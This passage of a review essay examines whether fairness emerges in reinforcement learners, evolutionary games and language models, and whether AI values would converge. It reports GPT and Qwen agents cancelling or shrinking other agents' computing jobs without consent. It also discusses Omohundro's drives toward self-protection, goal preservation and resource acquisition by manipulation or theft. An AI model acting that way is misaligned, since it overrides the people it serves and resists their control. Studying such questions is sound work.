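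Once a pair had settled on a division, it rarely changed. The 85% rate of even offers that Zhang and colleagues used as their selfish baseline therefore reflects a majority of fair pairs and a minority stuck with an unfair division, rather than players who each offer an even split 85% of the time. The responders in that minority had the same learning rule as everyone else but a different early history.

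The size of the low offer also mattered. When it was 10%, nearly all the players settled on even splits. At 45%, even and low offers were about equally common. This makes sense because a selfish responder has little reason to risk refusing 45% when it would gain only another 5%.

These learners refuse low offers, as people are well known to do, but without comparing payoffs. They are on the second rung of the ladder, since they share equally because it increases their own payoffs, and stop when their foresight or memory is too short for it to do so. People's refusals in a repeated ultimatum game can also come from bargaining, so they don't by themselves show that a player dislikes inequality.

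### What the learners had instead of reputation

Evolutionary models usually need additional mechanisms to produce the same result. In most of them, players imitate whoever earns more. A responder that refuses low offers immediately loses money, so others are less likely to copy it, and low offers spread. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, list the mechanisms that have produced fairness in such models, including reputation, random noise, empathy and a spatial structure in which players meet only their neighbours.

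Reputation promotes fairness because proposers can find out who refuses low offers and offer those players more. Spatial structure can help because fair players who live near each other mostly deal with each other, so they lose less to unfair players.

*Decoding fairness* concludes that reinforcement learners don't need these outside factors. That is true of the factors listed, but repeated play served as a substitute in the experiment. The same two players met repeatedly, and each knew what the other had done in the previous round, so a responder's refusals could change the offers it later received, much as a reputation would. In a version with 50 players in a line, the share of even splits stayed above 80%, but each player still dealt repeatedly with the same two neighbours and kept separate estimates for each. A stronger test would give every learner a new, anonymous partner in each round,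 so that refusing an offer could not improve the next one it received.

The limited choice of offers also helped produce the even split. In the main experiment, half was one of only three choices, and the other two were far from it. For a responder seeking more than 30% but less than an implausible 80%, half was the only option. The even split still emerged when the choices were 40%, 50% and 60%, but over a narrower range of memory and foresight. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real offers are continuous. Without an experiment that allows many possible offers, it is unclear whether these learners settle on half in particular or just on some division that both sides accept.

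Other studies more openly impose fairness from outside. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) looks at games in which one agent leads, the others follow, and leading is often an advantage. In one example, two players must choose between a film and a ballet. The leader picks their own favourite and gets 2 points, while the other player gets 1.

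The researchers added a mediator, another learner that decides who leads at each point, taking past rewards into account. Its goal is to maximise a measure of fairness, such as the lowest total reward among the players. Selfish leaders then learned to act fairly, because doing so could earn them another turn as leader. The design is useful, but the researchers had to write fairness into the mediator. The individual players were selfish in both experiments, so what a researcher concludes about fairness depends greatly on where they look for it.

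### The demand game

An even simpler game shows how equal division can become stable, and why it isn't the only possibility. Two players each claim a share of a cake without knowing the other's claim. If the claims total no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has used this game to ask how a norm of fair division could evolve among players who don't care about fairness.

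Suppose the possible claims are one third, one half and two thirds. The table gives the payoff to the player making the claim on the left:

| | Other claims 1/3 | Other claims 1/2 | Other claims 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Claims 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Claims 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Equal division is stable in a large population if players pair up at random and claims that earn more than average become more common. When nearly everyone claims half, those who do earn about 1/2. A rare modest player, who claims a third, gets only 1/3, and a rare greedy player, who claims two thirds, gets almost nothing, so both kinds die out.

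A population of half modest and half greedy players is stable too. Modest players always get 1/3. Greedy players get 2/3 when they meet a modest player, which happens half the time, so they also average 1/3. If greedy players increase to 60% of the population, they meet modest players only 40% of the time and average about 0.27, so their numbers fall. If they drop to 40%, they average 0.4 and their numbers recover. A newcomer who claims half can reach a deal only with modest players and averages 1/4, less than the 1/3 that both established types get.

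This second outcome is wasteful as well as unequal. Two greedy players get nothing when they meet, and two modest ones leave a third of the cake uneaten. The average player gets 1/3, compared with 1/2 under equal division. But no individual can do better by changing only their own claim.

The population's final state depends on its starting mixture of claims. In the standard growth equation, a claim's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In a numerical calculation using this equation, about 72% of starting mixtures lead to equal division and about 28% to the modest–greedy mixture, if all starting mixtures are equally likely. In the same calculation, the population always reaches equal division if at least a fifth of the players claim half at the start. Different assumptions about the available claims or how players meet would change these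 percentages.

Players' mistakes could also move a population from one pattern to another. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) analyses a two-population demand game in which players sometimes choose a worse option, and finds which division is stable in the long run.

The demand game gives equal division an advantage that doesn't depend on ancestry or feelings about inequality. This is the best argument so far for some kind of convergence, but it holds only if the players are interchangeable and neither has an advantage over the other. It also implies that a substantial minority of otherwise identical populations will settle into permanent inequality.

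### Rules that agents learn to enforce

The fourth rung of the ladder is a norm that members of a group share and enforce. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents learned to enforce rules about which berries to eat. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one of 24 kinds was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, all other berries became worth only 1 point to that agent. Because the delay was so long, agents without a rule to guide them never learned to avoid the poison.

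In a second condition, the other agents saw an agent change colour when it ate the poisonous berry. Agents could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the agent that fired and 35 from its target. If the target had changed colour, the agent that fired received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The agents first learned to punish offenders and then, because of the punishment, to avoid the berry.

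A third condition added a pointless taboo on one kind of harmless berry, with the same colour change and the same punishment for eating it. The agents learned faster to avoid the poison. The extra taboo gave them more offenders to practise on early in training, and they became better at punishing the right agents. In the middle of training, these groups earned significantly more in total than groups with only the useful rule. That advantage later disappeared, though they still ate less poison.

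*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) uses a formal model to make a related argument. It distinguishes important rules from silly ones, which don't directly affect anyone's welfare, and finds that groups with more silly rules do better if those rules place no burden on members. One reason is that silly rules give members more chances to see whether their group enforces its rules.

Köster and colleagues set the rules and rewarded agents for punishing, so their experiment shows how agents can learn to enforce a norm but not where norms come from. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues let the agents work out what their group disapproved of. Every agent could see who had punished whom, and in what circumstances. Each trained a classifier to predict whether the group would approve of another agent's behaviour. The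 designers also gave the agents a motive to punish whatever the group would punish.

In this set-up, if a few agents happen to punish some behaviour early on, the others learn to expect disapproval of it and start punishing it too. In two games that required collective action, the resulting norms reduced free riding and raised the agents' rewards. But the group could also settle on a norm worse than another it might have adopted, as human societies sometimes do.

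In both experiments, the agents' readiness to enforce a rule had little to do with what the rule required. They could learn to punish eating a harmless berry in exactly the same way as eating a poisonous one. Agents that learn this way could presumably enforce equal shares, or bigger shares for whichever agents arrived first. Learned enforcement may therefore help a fairness norm survive once a group has it, but it gives the group no particular reason to choose fairness. If anything, these studies suggest that independent groups would each develop norms, but that the norms would differ between groups.

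### Disappointment as a prediction error

The bracketed expression in the Q-learning rule is the prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than the learner estimated and negative when they turn out worse. A standard reinforcement learner therefore has a signal that corresponds closely to disappointment, although nobody designed it for that purpose and it need not involve any feeling. Leibo and colleagues point out that researchers have observed similar signals in the brain, and that this family of algorithms is a candidate theory of how animals learn habits.

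Suppose a learner trades tokens for food, with cucumber worth 1 and a grape worth 5, and ignore future rewards to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Learner's history | What it expects | What it gets | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cucumber, whatever its partner gets | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always grapes, until now | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| A grape half the time when grapes are in view | 3 | 1 | −2 |

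In the second row, where the learning rate is 0.1, the learner's estimate falls from 5 to 4.6 after one piece of cucumber and to about 2.4 after ten. The disappointment fades as the estimate approaches the value of cucumber. Roma's group proposed that capuchins react similarly to a downgrade.

The third row is closer to the disappointment hypothesis. The learner now associates seeing a grape with possibly getting one, so cucumber is worse than it expects whenever grapes are visible. The error is −2 whether the grape goes to a partner, into an empty compartment or back into the bowl, provided the learner's experience gives it no reason to distinguish these outcomes.

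In the first row, the partner can get a grape on every trial without affecting the learner, because the partner's food isn't in the update rule and has never helped the learner predict its own. A learner that can't observe the partner's reward can't be trained to respond to the difference between that reward and its own. This is also a practical limit on many of the methods described earlier. Vinitsky and colleagues note that most algorithms that reliably solve collective problems require agents to see each other's rewards or to redistribute them.

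Seeing a partner's reward isn't enough either. A selfish learner that watches its partner eat a grape will use the information only if it helps to predict or increase its own rewards. That could produce behaviour that looks like envy. For example, if better-rewarded partners usually go on to take the learner's apples, the learner may start avoiding them.

These conclusions follow from the update rule, not from an experiment with food-trading agents. A learner that receives less than it predicted would still eat the cucumber, because its estimated value for taking cucumber falls towards 1 but stays above the 0 it gets by refusing. Prediction error alone therefore doesn't explain why a capuchin throws food away. The explanation needs another factor, such as a past in which refusals brought better offers, or an emotional reaction that interrupts eating.

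*Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that unexpected events tend to cause unpleasant arousal, and that much norm enforcement may simply be unfriendliness towards someone whose unfamiliar behaviour has made us feel bad. In people and animals, then, a prediction error may lead to hostility, whereas in a standard learning agent it only changes an estimate.

### A capuchin-style test for agents

None of the experiments with selfish or evolved agents used the central comparison in the capuchin debate, in which the subject's own reward stays fixed while its partner's changes. Hughes and colleagues let agents destroy a richer player's apples, but those agents had inequity aversion built in. A fuller version of the test would be easy to run on agents that had to find fairness for themselves, and it could avoid several problems in the animal work.

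The proposal is as follows. After training in a social dilemma, an agent enters a new room and gets 1 point per trial for a simple task. It can also press a button that lowers its own reward to 0.8 and any partner's reward to 0.8 as well. A prize worth 5 points is visible in all but the first condition:

| Condition | Agent gets | Partner gets | What happens to the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | There is none |
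| Display | 1 | 1 | It appears and then disappears |
| Unequal | 1 | 5 | The partner gets it |
| Partner removed | 1 | (no partner) | It goes to the empty place |

A selfish agent should never press the button, because pressing always loses it 0.2 points. An agent with Fehr–Schmidt preferences should press it only in the unequal condition, and only if α is above 0.05, because doing nothing there is worth 1 − 4α and pressing is worth 0.8. An agent that reacts to the prize itself should press about as often in the display and partner-removed conditions as in the unequal one. The display condition, like Talbot's contrast condition for capuchins, keeps a partner in the room.

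Researchers could check that the test works by first running it on agents with a known α, which is impossible with monkeys. They could also train a hundred agents from different random starting points and count each training run, not each trial, as one subject. That would avoid the small samples that make most of the animal studies hard to interpret.

Some agents might press the button out of habit, because holding back a richer rival had benefited them during training. To test this, the experimenter could let them keep learning in the room, where each press loses the agent points and earns none back. A habit should gradually fade, but a preference that evolution had built into the agent's reward network should persist, because pressing would still produce an internal reward.

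The most informative version would vary the training. Some agents would evolve with permanent partners, while others could leave a partner and find a new one. In both groups, each reward network would be selected on its own agent's score. The cooperation hypothesis predicts that the second group will press the button more often in the unequal condition. If neither group did, that would be evidence that partner choice isn't enough to produce inequity aversion, at least in learners of this kind.

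## Language models and fairness learned from people

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing, including wills, pay disputes, sermons on generosity and published results of the ultimatum game. Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, using people's ratings of its answers or written principles of good conduct. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model earns reward for answers that people would probably prefer. The selfish learners in Gathering and the ultimatum game learned without human writing or feedback. If a language model splits ten dollars evenly, it may just have learned to do so from people.

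### A shared source instead of a shared ancestor

If inequity aversion is a conserved trait that humans and chimpanzees both inherited from their common ancestor, the two species provide only one piece of evidence about where it comes from. Similarly, 25 language models that all split money evenly would not be 25 independent examples of fairness emerging, because they all learned from much the same writing.

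Learning fairness from text is only partly like inheriting it from an ancestor. An ancestor passes on the mechanisms that produce a behaviour, such as parts of the brain, whereas text only records the behaviour, so a model could make human-like offers by quite different means. Text also contains a lot about how people think they ought to behave, so a model might copy those ideals instead of people's conduct. Developers can also strengthen or weaken a trait with further training far faster than evolution could.

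Biologists can also study species that branched off before a trait appeared. Ordinary language models have no equivalent, because all of them are trained on human writing. Agents trained from scratch without human writing come closest, but they also differ from language models in almost every other way.

A language model playing an economic game usually has nothing at stake either, since giving away five dollars only means writing a number. A preference based on comparison, the third rung of the ladder, requires giving something up, so even a very generous offer is weak evidence of such a preference unless training has tied the model's reward to its payoff in the game.

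### Offers and refusals

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models how they would divide sums from $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. They also asked for the lowest share each model would accept. The last column of the table rearranges the earlier cut-off formula to give the α that each acceptable share, s, would imply, α = s/(1 − 2s):

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
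|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

People typically offer 40 to 50%, and the pooled human α of 0.467 implies that they reject offers below about 24%. None of the six models is close to people on both measures. The implied values are rough, because each comes from an average over different sums and opponents.

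Inequity aversion alone can't explain the offers of the two most generous models. Once an offer passes one half, every extra dollar leaves the proposer with less money and further behind the other player, so a proposer with Fehr–Schmidt preferences would offer more than half only if it expected an even split to be refused. The models' explanations often mentioned the risk of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF made some models too polite, but they didn't test this.

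These extremes may be specific to the models tested, several of which are small. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and all five offered between 30% and 47%.

A language model may make offers in the human range for different reasons than people do. Recipients can refuse an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so a proposer who worries about refusals should offer more in the ultimatum game. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models and found that only five did so. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than people.

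In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did as dictators, and GPT, Qwen and Llama would accept less than people would as responders. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, this looks like a strong aversion to getting more than others and a weak aversion to getting less. The limited animal evidence suggests the opposite pattern. One plausible explanation for the models' pattern is that people tend to praise generosity and disapprove of spite, both in their writing and when they rate model responses, but this is a guess.

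The resemblance to people also weakens as a game goes on. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally regardless of contribution. People's contributions usually decline over repeated rounds. According to *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven models showed a decline, while seven contributed more at the end than at the start. Letting players pay to punish each other raises contributions among people, but final contributions fell in four of nine models when this was allowed.

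### Estimates of alpha and beta

A few researchers have estimated both Fehr–Schmidt parameters for a language model. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* reports estimates for GPT-4o by Lu, Dhanda, Chen and Hansen (2025). Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated the parameters for Gemma-7B in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*.

| | α (getting less) | β (getting more) |
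|---|---|---|
| People, pooled estimates | 0.467 | 0.331 |
| People, comparison for GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.454 | 0.542 |

Both models have a β above 0.5, the threshold above which someone would voluntarily give money away. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, GPT-4o's β would make defecting against a cooperator worth 5 − 5 × 0.67 = 1.65, well below the 3 from cooperating.

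The GPT-4o estimate is the better of the two because it draws on three games with the model in both roles. Corazzini and colleagues inferred β from offers in the ultimatum game, where a selfish proposer who fears refusal also offers close to half. Their α is hard to reconcile with their report that Gemma accepted practically any positive offer, since a responder that takes 1 out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125. Their pots ranged from 2 to 10 and allowed only whole-number offers, so the smallest pots may have pushed the estimate up. They also describe Gemma's α as much lower than the human figure, but they used a human range of 0.6 to 1.0, and Gemma's α is in line with the pooled average.

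*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied dictator games with models that anyone can download. Most of the models split the money about evenly, and the estimated inequality aversion exceeded typical human levels. Because the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse the offer, an even split there is stronger evidence of a high β than an even split in the ultimatum game.

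### How far wording changes the result

When Cook and colleagues then disguised the game, for example by presenting the division as a currency exchange, the models' choices shifted towards self-interest. Changing from the first person to the third also affected their choices systematically. A preference about payoffs shouldn't depend on whether the prompt looks like a sharing problem, though people are sensitive to framing too.

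Llama 3.3 70B's offers shifted the most in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. Their regression estimates that it offered another AI about 92% of a $10 pot when it played on its own behalf, and about 20% when it was advising a person. These offers are hard to attribute to a single attitude to inequality.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared three models' choices in 15 standard preference tests with their play in three social dilemmas. When the models were given no character to play, their test choices suggested more concern for others than their play did. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. But a description fitted to one game predicted choices in the other games fairly well, so the models had some consistent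 tendencies, to which the standard tests were a poor guide. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reported a similar weakness: models often failed to follow an explicit moral context when doing so would lower their payoffs.

A model might also recognise the game and repeat the published result. Araujo and Uhlig call this "Parrot Mode" and think it plays little or no part, judging by the reasons the models gave. That is weak evidence, because a model can learn from an experiment without citing it, and they also warn against taking the stated reasons at face value. Cook and colleagues did find references to the economics literature in models' reasoning, but didn't try to separate the effect of this knowledge from that of preference.

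### What further training does

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason step by step before answering. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasoning models cooperate in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, each with 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, so if all seven shared one pot, a player got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in. Before each round, players chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't.

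| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning, one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning, one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

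The reasoning models contributed less on average, and o1-mini's responses often included the explanation that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. But the paper's title claims more than the comparison supports, because OpenAI made all the reasoning models and they differ from the others in more than reasoning. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, although the high setting was run only once.

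To enforce cooperation, people punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66, whereas every language model rewarded more. A weak aversion among the language models to getting less than others would help explain the difference, because this aversion motivates punishment in the Fehr–Schmidt model.

In a larger and more recent comparison, reasoning mattered less than who made the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its "thinking" version 26.5%. Across all models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

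Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. Human writing can't have become both more and less cooperative in the same few years, so the difference probably comes from how each company used it. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites earlier studies in which carefully prompted models with only the first stage of training simulated people better than models trained to follow instructions. This second stage of training therefore seems to add something that the first does not.

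Researchers can also reward moral conduct directly. In 2024, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the prisoner's dilemma, with rewards based on either utilitarian aims or duties. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that the trained models applied the moral framework to similar games, but argues that these games were too close to the training games to show that it generalised. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on examples instead of rewards. They worked out the best moves for a selfish player and for a moral one, and trained a separate version of the model on each set. As with the inequity-averse agents of 2018, the designers of both fine-tuning projects chose the values first, so neither project tests whether a model would develop them through play.

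### Separate agents for separate people

Language models increasingly act for different people who share the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value using Claude Opus 5 and 32% using Claude Sonnet 5, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% and 12%.

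Much of the trouble had more mundane causes than selfishness. As teams grew, fewer agents did anything at all. In another setting, agents arranged shared meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Making agents read their messages before ordering fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

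GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually achieved more in runs with this interference, so an agent that cancels another's job may be trying to improve efficiency rather than acting out of envy.

Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the benefits were spread, using the Jain index, which for n users with outcomes x is (Σx)² / (n · Σx²). Opus 5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. If four users each achieve 10% of what they wanted, the index is 1, its maximum. If three achieve 80% and one achieves 20%, it is about 0.86, although everyone is better off than in the first group. A high score shows only that outcomes are equal, which is the lowest rung of the ladder.

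### Separating copying from rediscovery

The training text of all these models included writing about fairness. A direct test of its effect would be to remove writing about fair division from a model's training text, then train copies of the model on social dilemmas by reinforcement learning, rewarding each copy only for its own payoff. A control model would be trained the same way, but with the same amount of unrelated text removed instead. If both models came to share equally, learning through play would be enough to produce equal sharing. If only the control did, the writing about fair division would have caused the difference.

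Filtering ideas about fairness out of the training text would be difficult because they turn up in stories, the rules of games and complaints about queues, and a model might reconstruct them from what was left. Changing what the text teaches about fairness would be more practical. One model could learn from text in which everyone treats equal shares as normal, and another from text in which whoever arrives first gets two thirds. Both models would then play for real rewards.

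The result would need careful interpretation because, as in the demand game, an unequal convention can survive even if nobody believes in it. Some agents should therefore be free to leave a partner and find another, since the cooperation hypothesis predicts that fairness should emerge under those conditions. If the second model then moved to equal shares despite having read that first arrivals deserve more, that would be good evidence that it had rediscovered fairness. The capuchin-style test could then show whether it had acquired a preference for fairness or only a useful policy.

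None of these studies ran that experiment, but *Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to its first half. The researchers gave language models further training on prosocial or antisocial descriptions of AI users, then had them play a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner who may return some of it. One model, OLMo, sent an unfamiliar person $2.30 before this training, $3.40 after the prosocial version and $1.10 after the antisocial version. When the partner was a device with a record of ten reciprocal exchanges, models with the two kinds of training sent almost the same amount, $8.90 and $9.00. This is evidence that models copy trust from text and adjust it to a partner's record, but the experiment didn't test whether they would learn to divide things fairly without being taught.

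## The claim that the values of AI systems will converge

The value convergence claim is that sufficiently capable or social minds will tend to arrive at similar values, whatever their origins. If it is true, AI systems might become fair without anyone teaching them to be. The animal research could support it through an argument like this:

1. Fairness arose separately in many lineages.
2. It did so because cooperation requires it.
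3. AI systems will face the same requirement.
4. So AI systems will come to value fairness.

A language model that copies fairness from human writing doesn't help this argument, which has to hold for machines that learned nothing from us.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is doubtful, because inequity aversion is firmly established only in humans. The claim about many lineages is easier to defend if "fairness" just means avoiding bad deals, as baboons do when they refuse to work with selfish partners. But an argument that starts from avoiding bad deals needs another premise to reach a conclusion about valuing fairness.

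Cooperation doesn't require a dislike of inequality. Cleaner fish cooperate without it, and the agents with evolved reward networks in Cleanup apparently did too. Fairness is more plausibly one of several things that help partners stay together.

Machines may have alternatives that animals lack. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a goal in its own right and let others verify that it has this goal. Agents that could do this would be reliable partners without caring about equal shares, and they could keep even very unequal bargains.

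AI systems also probably will not face the same pressure as animals. An animal that keeps getting the smaller share in a partnership goes hungry, and it may be able to leave. When an AI agent accepts a bad deal, the loss usually falls on its user, and the developer decides whether to change the agent. Developers will probably favour agents that bargain well, which is a kind of selection, but it may not favour fairness because customers may want an agent that gets them more than half.

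### Arguments for convergence

The economist Ken Binmore, like Skyrms, explains fairness without assuming that people already care about it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can settle into many different arrangements, each stable because nobody gains by departing from it alone. Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved to help people choose one of these arrangements without a fight. Skyrms's demand game, in which most starting populations end up dividing equally, suggests why they so often choose equal shares.

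Neither argument depends on human biology, so both could apply to machines. But they explain why a group would have a stable rule for dividing resources, not why its members would care about the rule for its own sake. Which rules are stable also depends on what each party could do if negotiations failed, so a change in power can change the rule.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry applies similar reasoning to morality as a whole, which he regards as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. He and his colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and found that people almost always considered them good. These include returning favours and dividing disputed resources, as well as deferring to superiors and respecting prior possession. The last two also prevent fights, but they can leave people with very unequal shares. Machines that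 converged on this kind of morality might therefore adopt norms of rank and ownership as readily as norms of equality.

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, extends the idea to civilisations that never make contact. He suggests that each could reason out which norms most others would support. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. This norm would protect what each party already has, but it gives little guidance on how to divide something new.

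Critch developed the argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. For example, two people who lose contact in Paris might both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking beings from a vast range of civilisations whether stealing is good or bad, with each trying to give the most common answer.

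He argues that they would say "bad". Any complex group needs stable expectations about who controls what, and stealing disrupts them. It is hard to describe a working society whose general rule is that stealing is good. The argument against stealing is therefore simpler, and because each respondent expects the others to notice this, "bad" becomes the obvious answer.

The thought experiment assumes that everyone wants to agree and has only two answers to choose from, so it leaves out much of what makes real moral disagreement difficult. Critch also distinguishes between recognising a norm, endorsing it and following it. A civilisation of thieves could give the expected answer and still steal. He thinks agents have a practical reason to follow such norms, because predictable agents find partners more easily, but he writes that shared morality "won't necessarily control AIs". His argument therefore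 supports the claim that very different minds would understand the same norms more strongly than the claim that they would have the same values.

### Orthogonality and shared subgoals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

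Bostrom accepts part of the reasoning from animals. He thinks intelligent aliens from a social species might well resent free riders and care about their reputations, because evolution could have given them those motives. But he argues that an artificial mind need not care about such things at all.

Someone who believes in objective moral facts might reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that fairness is right. Bostrom answers that a machine could be very good at planning and still lack the ability to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. The philosopher Vincent Müller objects that the usual argument for AI risk relies on two meanings of intelligence. It assumes general intelligence when claiming that machines could escape our control, but only instrumental intelligence when claiming that they could have any goal. This objection is fair, since a machine that could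 think about anything could also question its own goals. But a machine that questioned its goals wouldn't necessarily adopt fairness instead.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. If he is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee fair values, but this doesn't settle which values developers will produce. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a machine whichever goal we choose.

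Machines with different final goals might converge on some of the same subgoals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and extra computing power would help it win more games. It therefore has reasons to protect itself, preserve its goal and acquire resources. A robot with almost any other goal would have the same reasons.

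Sharing these subgoals wouldn't bring the robots' values closer together. A chess robot and a sand-counting robot both need electricity, and the more their needs overlap, the more they have to compete for. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways for such systems to get resources from others. He recommends building machines with cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them, because he expects the drives to be harmful if nothing counters them.

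### From fair dealing to fair values

Which of those methods yields the most depends partly on the balance of power. Suppose two parties can either agree on how to divide 10 units or fight over them. If they fight, the winner takes all 10, and each side loses 2 units in the fighting. If they are evenly matched, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from a fight, so both prefer an even split. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 7 from a fight and the other expects −1. They may still avoid fighting, but the stronger side has no selfish reason to accept less than 7.

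Agents may therefore abandon a strategy that works among equals when one side becomes much stronger. A review posted under *Acausal normalcy* similarly objects that agents with little to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them. A powerful agent might still behave well in case it later meets a more powerful one, but this would protect weaker agents only if it took that possibility seriously and expected the more powerful agent to care how it had treated them.

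Whether an agent stays fair after a change in power depends on why it was fair. An agent that prefers fair outcomes might continue to act fairly, but selfish learners like those in the ultimatum game would stop once fairness no longer increased their own rewards.

A policy can sometimes turn into a preference. Omohundro describes Carl Shulman's suggestion that an agent might add a desire for retaliation to its own goals, even though it would lose by retaliating, and then reveal the change to deter others from harming it. This resembles the theory that anger makes people refuse unfair offers and so earns them a useful reputation. A selfish machine could plausibly acquire something like resentment this way. The machine would then punish others for treating it badly, but the change would give it no reason to mind getting more than they do. Such changes would probably be exceptions, since Bostrom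 expects agents to protect their existing final goals in most circumstances.

Agents that all valued fairness could still disagree about how to make most divisions. One might want to equalise rewards, another effort, and another progress relative to each agent's abilities. They might also disagree about who is entitled to a share. Critch considers a civilisation that forbids theft among its members but steals from outsiders. He argues that it already accepts the principle against theft but applies it too narrowly.

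A commenter on the Alignment Forum replied that such a civilisation would treat stealing from members and stealing from outsiders as separate questions, and might expect wide agreement that stealing from outsiders is good. This is a serious objection because Critch's method starts with a question that someone has already framed, and the framing can determine who is protected. For example, a question about how people should share meat fairly among themselves leaves out the interests of the animal killed for it.

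### Are language models' preferences becoming more alike?

The most direct evidence of convergence among current AI systems comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, chosen to fit the model's answers:

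P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ converts the gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 0% or 100%.

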